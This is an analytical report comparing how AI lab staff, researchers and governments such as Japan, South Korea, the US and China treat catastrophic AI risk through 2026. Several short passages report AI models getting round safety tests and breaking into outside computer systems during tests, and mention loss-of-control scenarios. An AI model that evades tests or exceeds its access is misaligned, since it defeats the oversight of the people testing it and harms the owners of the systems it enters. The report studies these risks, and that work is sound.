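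The best-known sign of concern among staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies on the day it appeared, and the count on the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website later reached 1,171. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of slowing frontier development. Stan notes that they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

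Many of the signatories work on more than safety. They include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who help decide how fast the models advance. Some signatories explained their reasons publicly. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google who had spent three years testing what AI models can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still been "a shock". Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". At least some of the people closest to frontier models are therefore seriously worried about catastrophe.

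The signatures don't show how worried the average employee is. The website doesn't give the number of people who could have signed. If 10,000 employees were eligible, about 12% signed, but if 50,000 were, only about 2% did. Even an exact share wouldn't show the average level of worry, because people had different reasons for not signing. Some may think the danger is exaggerated, some may never have seen the statement, and others may want an immediate halt and consider the request too weak. Signatories could also differ greatly in how worried they are, since someone with only mild doubts might still want governments to have the option of slowing down.

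A petition also records only the people who agree with it. UCL's survey could include researchers who weren't worried, and 1.4% of the answers said that nothing about AI worried the respondent. An OpenAI employee who felt the same way would not appear among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Who joins the laboratories, and what they can say

Selection can produce a very large gap even if working near the frontier has no effect on worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer before the event was 40–60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The audience is very unlikely to have worked closer to the frontier than the researchers did. Small changes in wording and more than two years of progress in AI may explain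 part of the difference, but people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried to begin with.

Frontier laboratories hire people specifically to work on safety, so comparing a laboratory's whole staff with academics who study, say, image recognition would exaggerate how much working near the frontier increases worry. It would be fairer to compare safety researchers at laboratories with safety researchers at universities, and engineers who train frontier models with engineers who train smaller ones. Selection can also have the opposite effect, because some of the most worried people refuse or leave laboratory jobs. The best way to measure both effects would be to survey the same people before they join a laboratory, a year or two later, and again if they leave.

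How much people worry about AI risk may depend as much on knowing the arguments as on seeing the models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that students who had taken a class in AI were more likely to agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

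All of this could happen in a city without a frontier laboratory, which fits the networks explanation better than the proximity one. But the direction of cause is uncertain here too, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. AI Impacts makes the same point about its own result.

Employers' interests affect what staff say in public and could make them sound either more or less worried than they are. A company raising money benefits if investors believe that its models are close to transforming the world, and warnings about the models' power can help persuade investors of this. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their employees took little risk by signing it. The statement also calls for a way to slow every developer at once, which would hurt a single company less than slowing down alone. But staff who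 own shares in a laboratory have a reason to play down dangers that could lead to strict regulation. Anonymous surveys reduce pressure from employers, though people can still persuade themselves that their own work is safe.

### Researchers in China and the rest of Asia

The best regional figures come from the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, the median probability of extinction was 10% among researchers who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. Asian graduates had also expected powerful AI sooner in the 2016 survey, though that doesn't necessarily mean they feared it more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that survey, which asked 352 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected an even chance of this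 within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The figures for China and the United States were 28 and 76 years.

The second result may not mean much. When AI Impacts asked the wider question of how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% for every region. Both surveys classified people by where they took their first degree. A graduate of a Beijing university who works for Google in California counts as Asian, so the figures can't show whether working near a frontier laboratory makes a difference. They do count against the cultural explanation, under which people who grew up in Asia should be less worried than Westerners.

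A professor from China, however, told Field and colleagues that people there considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants from Germany and Britain reported similar scepticism in their countries. If these impressions are accurate, Chinese laboratories have come close to the frontier without adopting Silicon Valley's outlook, and DeepMind's presence in London has not spread that outlook to British researchers in general. That would seriously weaken the proximity hypothesis, but the evidence is a few second-hand remarks about one scenario.

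These surveys include too few researchers working in Asia for a firm comparison. UCL's survey had about 300 respondents working in China and roughly 130 in India. If they named existential risk as often as researchers elsewhere, about ten people in China and four in India would have named it, and a few answers more or less would change the ranking. The Delphi panel had 17 members from all of Asia.

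## Do host governments treat catastrophic risk more seriously?

Governments' concern is easier to observe than researchers' concern, because governments sign statements, pass laws and pay for testing. But the evidence is mixed. The United States and China signed neither of the two main international statements on frontier AI in autumn 2026, while Canada, Finland and Norway signed both. At home, however, the American and Chinese governments can each keep a model off the market, which most non-host governments can't do.

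### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

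The text refers to "serious risks to safety and security" and says that AI must stay under human control, but it does not mention extinction or mass casualties. As evidence, it cites recent cases of AI systems that got round safety tests and broke into real computer systems. It comes close to describing loss of control but does not use the phrase. Stubb's office used stronger language when it announced the initiative. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) notes that the UN secretary-general counts uncontrolled AI among three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises.

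The announcement also cites recent warnings by the heads of the largest American AI companies about the direction of their own companies. So two leaders whose countries have no frontier laboratory had those warnings in mind, much as Rishi Sunak did in 2023. This supports the publicity mechanism, but not the idea that publicity works best in the country where the laboratory is. News of the break-ins also reached other countries, and anyone in Helsinki could read about them.

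At launch, 22 leaders had signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The Finnish president's official list includes Singapore, Canada, Germany and Australia, but not Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. A day later, the count had risen to 21 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. France's absence was the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. By 24 September, the Japanese news site Gigazine listed France as a signatory, but still not the United States or China.

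The absence of the three host governments at launch is only weak evidence that hosting a frontier laboratory made them reluctant to sign. Of the 193 UN member states, 173 were missing from the list, so there is a 72% chance that three members picked at random would all have been missing. The hosts' absence is more striking when they are compared with other rich countries, many of which signed, although Japan and South Korea did not.

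Britain's absence may have had more to do with diplomacy than with indifference. According to Stanciuc, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. A plan to lead its own negotiations would have given Britain a reason not to join someone else's.

### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, most of whom joined by video. The resulting Paris Call is more explicit about catastrophe than the September text. It commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework should also cover risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

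Some of the commitments are fairly specific. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk, so signatory companies can still decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable.

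Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and describes the list as open and "being updated". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc counted six countries. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, contradicts the Dutch list, reporting that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did not sign.

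The most likely explanation is that three countries joined late. The Canadian page last changed on the evening of 9 November, and its text seems to be an earlier draft. It calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both add "verification". A journalist using the early list would have counted six states and left out Japan.

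Signing would also have been consistent with Japan's other statements at the time. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), Takaichi told the Paris meeting that advanced AI brings new security challenges such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Japan and France also stressed the need for deeper cooperation against safety and security risks from AI models in a joint statement, summarised in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）*. But the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that appears on the Canadian list, so a clerical mistake is possible. Japan probably signed, though only the Japanese or French government could confirm it.

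The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta did not. If the Dutch list is right, the British government signed even though the owner of Google DeepMind did not. China did not sign.

### What the host governments do at home

The American government has more power over frontier models than any other, and has used it. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department also issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's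 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Fear of catastrophe may be only part of the motive. The directive targeted only foreign nationals, which makes sense if officials feared foreign misuse or wanted to keep an advantage over rivals. It would do little against loss of control, since a model could escape from an American user as easily as from a foreign one. The Information (2026) reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, which makes it hard to tell what the government is looking for.

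The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more specific, warning that the most powerful systems may pose "novel national security risks" such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigns the evaluation of these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The plan is mostly about outcompeting other countries, and it treats catastrophic misuse as a risk to manage while doing so.

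California's 2025 law on frontier AI is one of the few anywhere to define catastrophic risk. It sets the threshold at an incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks. Because most American frontier laboratories are in California, the law is good evidence for the responsibility mechanism, in which officials worry about what they have the power to regulate, though it reveals less about the federal government's views.

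Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligent AI. None of these proposals had become law by early December, so they are evidence of their sponsors' fears but not of what the government as a whole is prepared to do.

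Britain has less power over developers but focuses more clearly on catastrophe. When the government renamed its institute in 2025, it described the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. The institute also studies loss of control. In July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, with Canada's safety institute among the partners. Few governments have paid for such research. Because it has no obvious commercial or military benefit to Britain, funding it is better evidence of concern about catastrophe than export controls are.

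China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national committee on cybersecurity standards, explicitly addresses loss of control. The first edition, in September 2024, listed the risk that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and attempt to "seize control from humans". Version 2.0, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. It also covers the danger that AI will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to strengthen monitoring of AI risks and supervision of AI safety.

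However, the framework is guidance, and China's clearest statements of concern about catastrophic risk have little legal force. The country's binding rules are mostly meant to address other problems. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public, which gives regulators real power over release. But the accompanying technical standard mainly covers banned political content, discrimination and infringements of people's rights. A Chinese official could refuse to register a model because it might help someone make a pathogen, but the system grew out of censorship and consumer protection. China's strictest rules are therefore weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

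All three host governments take catastrophic misuse seriously enough to name it in official documents. They differ much more on loss of control, which is prominent in Chinese guidance and British research but nearly absent from the American plan. The American government has written the least about this risk even though the United States is nearest the frontier, which suggests that nearness to the frontier is not the main cause of official concern.

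### Concern in Canada, Finland, Norway and Singapore

Canada fits the networks explanation best. Mark Carney's government and Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero, both endorsed the Paris Call, and Canada has had a safety institute since November 2024, with an initial C$50 million over five years. Researchers who worry about catastrophe were working in Montreal long before then, and ministers could easily consult them. But South Korea, which has no one of Bengio's prominence, opened its own institute in the same month. Both countries had agreed at an international summit that May to cooperate through such institutes, so the timing probably reflects diplomacy more than the influence of local experts. Canada also depends on American models, and its signatures alone are not enough to tell whether networks or dependence mattered more.

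Dependence and economic priorities together are a more convincing explanation for Finland. It has no frontier project to protect, so strict rules would cost its companies little. It is also in the EU, where the AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Finland's leaders can therefore campaign for similar rules worldwide without imposing anything new at home.

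Norway is outside the EU and has no vote on EU laws, so dependence is a stronger explanation there. Its ministers also joined the Nordic and Baltic statement on relying on a few providers. Støre argued in September that development must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control, which is a different worry from losing access to a product. An international institution would give Norway a say in decisions that American and Chinese companies now make without it. Still, Norway often leads in international diplomacy, and some of its enthusiasm may have little to do with AI.

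Singapore is the strongest evidence against the cultural explanation, which predicts low concern across Asia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the September call, while no Japanese, South Korean or Indian leader did. Singapore had already joined Britain and the United States in testing models, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. Its government and universities work in English, so ideas about AI safety can spread there easily. Singapore also has an economic interest in being trusted by both Washington and Beijing. Exposure through testing and professional networks explains Singapore's position better than dependence on foreign models alone, because Japan, South Korea and India depend on them too.

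These four countries are examples of governments that take catastrophic risk seriously without hosting a frontier laboratory. They can't establish that hosting has no effect, because a search for worried governments without a laboratory would pick out these four and leave out the far larger number that have neither signed anything nor set up an institute.

### Why signatures are weak evidence

A host government gives up much more than Finland does by signing the September call. Mandatory testing would delay American and Chinese products, and an institution that verifies compliance would need access to laboratories in California, Beijing and Hangzhou. The American or Chinese government may refuse to sign because it distrusts its rival or dislikes outside oversight, no matter how worried it is about catastrophic risk. Finland has no frontier company that could complain and no laboratory for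 foreign inspectors to visit.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a worried government without a laboratory signs 80% of the time and an indifferent one 50% of the time, because signing is easy and pleases allies. An observer who is initially 50% confident that a government is worried should become only 62% confident after it signs. Now suppose that a worried host signs 20% of the time and an indifferent one 10%. A refusal should lower the observer's confidence from 50% to only 47%. Other numbers would give different results, but we learn very little from a refusal whenever worried governments also have strong reasons to refuse.

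Earlier declarations show that signatures can depend on who was invited and how the text was worded. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, the United States, Britain, China, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Singapore all endorsed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Finland and Norway, the two governments behind the September call, did not sign it. Judged by that declaration alone, all three host governments would seem concerned about catastrophic risk and the two Nordic governments would not. Finland and Norway are unlikely to have gone from unconcerned in 2023 to the most concerned in the world three years later.

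A government can refuse to sign a declaration because it considers the text too weak. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the general declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China and India signed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text did not do enough to address national security. That may not have been Britain's real reason, but counting its refusal as a lack of concern would contradict its stated position.

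Signing an AI document does not always show concern about catastrophe. A week after the Paris Call, officials from the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and three other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). South Korea and India had signed neither of the autumn's safety statements, but evidently not because they were reluctant to sign such documents in general. They signed this one, which was about protecting technology among partners of the United States and did not include China.

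Signing the September call does not necessarily show that a government worries about catastrophic AI risk. The signatories include Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Türkiye, which have played little part in the debate about AI catastrophe. Their leaders may be sincerely worried, but the text also includes a promise not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and it appeared during the UN's busiest diplomatic week of the year. A government that has never discussed loss of control could have signed for those reasons alone.

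The digital ministers of the G7, which includes the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, met online on 20 October. The meeting produced a chair's statement on the safety of frontier AI, which raised the option of a high-level expert group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Ministers don't sign a chair's statement, so we can't tell from it how strongly each of them supported it.

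The risks a government names can even depend on which meeting it is addressing. Speaking for Japan in Paris, Takaichi raised loss of control. Japanese vice-minister 大西 (Onishi) listed disinformation, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and cyber threats in a statement to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a wider international forum (*ＡＩガバナンスに関するグローバル・ダイアログ 大西政務官ステートメント（仮訳）*). A researcher who read only one of these statements would get a very different idea of how seriously Japan takes the worst outcomes than someone who read only the other.

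### Scoring the countries both ways

The table below scores each country out of four. A country gets one point for signing each of two statements, based on the September call's launch list and the Dutch list for the Paris Call. It also gets one point for having a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and one for having a domestic power, already in force, to keep a general-purpose model off the market.

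| Country | September call | Paris Call | Signatures | Public testing | Power over release | Measures at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | 0 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Britain | No | Yes | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| China | No | No | 0 | Yes | Yes, mainly over content | 2 |
| Japan | No | Probably | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| South Korea | No | No | 0 | Yes | Not yet enforced | 1 |
| India | No | No | 0 | No | No | 0 |
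| Canada | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | 2 | No | Yes, through EU law | 1 |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | 2 | No | No | 0 |
| Singapore | Yes | No | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. China gets the point for testing because the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for risks such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. India has a safety institute, but it has focused on problems such as bias and deepfakes. Norway would gain a point once the EU's rules on general-purpose models apply there.

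The three host countries average 0.3 points for signatures, the same as Japan, South Korea and India. Canada, Finland, Norway and Singapore average 1.75. The first comparison doesn't support the proximity hypothesis and the second counts against it, although the second is unfair because those four countries were included in the table for showing concern. Using the Canadian list for the Paris Call would remove one point each from Britain and Japan, leaving all six main countries at zero.

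Domestic measures give the opposite result. The hosts average 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for Japan, South Korea and India and 0.75 for the other four countries. The United States and China rise from the bottom of the ranking to the top, while Norway falls from the top to the bottom. Only three of the 20 possible groups of three drawn from the six main countries score as high as the hosts, so chance alone would produce this result 15% of the time. This is more favourable to the hypothesis than GlobeScan's survey of young adults, but it is still not strong evidence.

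Small changes to the scoring weaken the result further. China gets a point for its power over release, but that power is mainly over content, and removing the point doubles the probability of a chance result to 30%. If China keeps its point and South Korea gets one for its AI law, whose penalties do not yet apply, the probability rises to 35%.

The domestic score also favours hosts by design, just as the signature score favours other countries. A government with no frontier developer has less to license, and its testers need permission from companies abroad. Norway could be more worried than the United States and still score zero. The domestic score best measures responsibility, and the prediction holds up fairly well on that measure. The United States and China have the power to stop a release, while Britain has to ask the developer to do so.

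It would be fairer to compare what each government gives up for safety. The United States gives something up when it orders a domestic company to delay its best model for safety reasons, as Britain does when it funds research that no company will pay for. A non-host might show similar concern by paying for its own testers or by barring public services from using a model that has failed a safety test. Britain and Canada have funded some work of this kind, and the United States has delayed releases, though partly because of rivalry. By this standard, neither hosts nor non-hosts clearly treat the risk more seriously.

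## Did concern in Japan, South Korea and India rise without a frontier laboratory?

Official concern about catastrophic AI risk rose clearly in Japan during 2026, although the country still had no frontier laboratory. The government's AI plan of December 2025 listed risks such as false answers, bias and disinformation. Eleven months later, a government working group proposed penalties for AI companies that defy orders meant to prevent cyberattacks, terrorism with biological weapons and dangerous unexpected behaviour by AI. South Korea changed less, partly because its law already contained safety duties. India's main policy documents on AI came out before the most alarming models of 2026, so they can't show how the Indian government reacted to those models.

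Japan's language, culture and wealth were much the same in November 2026 as in December 2025, so they can't explain why its government changed its approach. Neither can hosting a frontier laboratory, since Japan had none. But this doesn't prove that hosting has no effect, because Japan could have become more worried and still be less worried than the United States. Comparing Japan at the two dates can only test whether concern grows without a laboratory at home.

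By May 2024, ministers from Japan, South Korea and India had already endorsed a statement on severe AI risks, at the Seoul AI summit. These risks included help with chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Addressing them in later national plans and laws would be a better sign of concern than endorsing the statement.

### Japan before Claude Mythos

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025, mainly to promote the technology. The Cabinet Office explains on its web page about the law that Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and that many people were anxious about the risks. The law gave the government few ways to deal with those risks. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), officials may collect information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and offer companies guidance and advice. Companies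 are supposed to cooperate, but face no penalty if they don't.

The cabinet adopted the first plan under this law, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. It aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Its list of risks included false answers, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and disinformation. Cyberattacks were the only national security risk on the list, and the plan did not mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. Ministers wanted to manage the risks partly to "dispel public anxiety", which they saw as an obstacle to wider use of AI.

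In 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code includes checking for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and for models that could copy themselves. None of these risks appeared in Japan's own plan two years later. The government agreed that the risks were serious, but their salience at home was low.

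The plan was more ambitious about testing. It promised to double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, with the British institute's staff of about 200 as the benchmark. Four days earlier, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had gone further, proposing in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) that developers from around the world ask the Japanese institute to test their frontier models before release.

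Some Japanese politicians were therefore interested in frontier models months before Claude Mythos became public. Their example was Britain, which complicates the argument against hosting as an explanation for concern. If a laboratory in London helped Britain build a strong institute, and Japan then copied it, hosting did have an effect in Japan. But that effect did not depend on Japan having a laboratory, and any country could have copied the institute.

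### What changed in Japan in 2026

Claude Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) reported on 22 May that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to it within two weeks, before the public. The government and companies hoped to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers found them. Japan's financial regulator had already warned banks and other institutions about the model. MLex's *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* reported that the government also announced cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos and other frontier models.

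On 19 June the government published a draft revision of its six-month-old plan. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) describes the draft as written with models like Mythos in mind. The draft emphasised the growing risk of cyberattacks and promised more cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers. The cabinet adopted the final version on 14 July, and Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) again names Mythos as part of the background.

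The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) lists graver risks than the first plan did. They include "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions" and cyberattacks in which an AI system finds a weakness, plans the attack and carries it out without human help. Under the plan, police and other agencies are to prepare for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The AI Safety Institute is to test frontier models for threats to national security, and ministries are to keep reviewing the rules, including the AI law itself.

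The July plan is still mainly about using more AI, and it repeats the goal of becoming the world's most AI-friendly country. Its account of the risks does not mention human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The plan lists "AI creating AI" among the technology's recent advances, next to better reasoning and the ability to process images and sound, although many researchers at frontier laboratories consider it one of the most serious dangers.

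The date of the revision is poor evidence that Mythos caused it. A Cabinet Office paper from April 2026 records that on 19 December 2025, before ministers had adopted the first plan, the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for a fuller one by the summer. She wanted it to cover investment targets, regulatory reform, training and data. By the end of March, officials had also held three meetings on strengthening the AI Safety Institute. Japan would therefore have had a new plan in mid-2026 even without Mythos. The model is a better explanation for the new material on autonomous cyberattacks, which Takaichi had not listed among her topics.

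In the summer of 2026, AI models from American companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. The incidents gave the Japanese media a concrete example of AI doing something its developers did not intend. News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety*, published in October, quotes a technology specialist at the broadcaster TBS, who compared such behaviour to a runner taking a taxi after being told to win a marathon. The article also discusses AI that improves itself with less and less human involvement. Japanese readers could therefore follow much the same debate as Americans while Japan's own frontier efforts were still at an early stage.

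In October the government began to reconsider the law and set up a working group of seven members, including academics, lawyers and business representatives. According to 日本時事新聞, it did so because of growing concern that highly capable AI could seriously endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. At the first meeting, on 28 October, one member suggested that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Another asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely, since the existing law assumes that harm has already occurred. At the Paris meeting on 9 November, Takaichi promised to review the law.

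### Cyberattacks or loss of control

News reports differ on the purpose of Japan's planned bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) presents it as a response to cyberattacks and suggests that the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The Kyodo news agency, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), presents it as a response to threats such as AI slipping out of control. According to IT之家's report of 12 November, Kyodo had described an earlier draft as a way to deal with both attacks and loss of control.

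日本時事新聞 reports that the working group's outline of 18 November limits the new rules to AI that could cause serious disruption through cyberattacks, through terrorism with weapons such as pathogens or nuclear material, or through unexpected behaviour. Jiji emphasised the first of these dangers and Kyodo the third. According to Kyodo, developers would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or produce a biological weapon, and would have to prevent the models from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers.

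The last requirement closely matches the summer's incidents, and nothing like it appeared in the December plan, so it is the clearest evidence that officials were responding to specific events abroad. It brings Japanese officials closer to what researchers usually fear when they talk about losing control of AI, but still falls well short of describing it. A company can shut down a model that has broken into a server, whereas researchers usually fear a system that the company may not be able to shut down because it has copied itself elsewhere or resists correction.

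The table compares the three Japanese documents.

| Document | Cyberattacks | Mass-casualty weapons | Unintended behaviour | Duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, December 2025 | Named in a list | Not mentioned | False or inappropriate answers | Voluntary |
| Second plan, July 2026 | Attacks that AI plans and carries out itself | Preparation for terrorism | Large failures from chains of malfunctions | Voluntary, with a review of the law |
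| Outline of a bill, November 2026 | Covered | Covered | Unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption | Binding, with penalties for defying the government |

If officials thought a company's safeguards were inadequate, they would first recommend changes. If the company ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act, and it would be penalized only if it defied the order. The company would also have to report serious harm and answer official requests for information. The rules would cover foreign services once their use in Japan reached a certain level.

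As of late November, the bill's outline did not specify how capable a model must be for the bill to cover it, how large the penalties would be or when parliament would receive the bill. The outline rejected any general regulation of AI development and kept the policy of promoting the technology. Google had urged the working group to avoid duties that apply before a model's release, while Anthropic had supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Anthropic was therefore openly arguing for regulation in a country where it does not do its main development work, which is easier to explain by publicity and networks than by hosting.

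But News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported on 29 November that a government council was looking for rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027. Five days earlier, a separate panel had begun to discuss who should pay when an AI agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) reported. Catastrophic risk had become one of several government concerns, but growth was still the main one.

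### South Korea had a safety law before the 2026 models

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, more than a year before Mythos, and it took effect in January 2026. Like the Japanese law, it is meant partly to promote the industry, but it also puts binding duties on developers, which the Japanese law does not. A company with a very large model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The act also gives the country's AI Safety Institute a legal basis.

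The act's accompanying decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, the same as in California's law and ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4's training used about five times the South Korean threshold. South Korean developers have trained much smaller models, so the safety duties would currently apply mainly to foreign companies. A government worried only about its own laboratories would have had little reason to impose them.

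Haggard and McKinney (2026), two former American diplomats, emphasise in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that the law covers foreign systems that affect the South Korean market and requires large foreign developers to appoint a representative in the country. They also point out that the science ministry is still working out what a safety assessment must contain, and will continue into 2027.

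The act shows that South Korea could regulate frontier models without hosting a frontier laboratory, but it is only moderate evidence of concern about catastrophe. Its safety duties for very large models do not mention extinction, engineered pathogens or loss of control. Its separate rules for "high-impact" AI cover uses such as hiring, loans and medical devices, where the likely harms are serious but not catastrophic. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, which would be negligible for a frontier laboratory even once fines apply.

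There was more legislative activity after Mythos. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August. The most relevant, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that highly capable models were already making such threats real, and that the act had no separate system for dealing with them. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and a third would require security checks before public bodies use AI.

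These bills are weak evidence about the government, because members of South Korea's parliament introduce thousands of bills each term and most never become law. Several of the nine had nothing to do with security. One would relax the rule that AI-generated images must carry a label, and others would protect workers or children. At most, the bills suggest that a few politicians in both main parties had begun to see advanced AI as a security problem.

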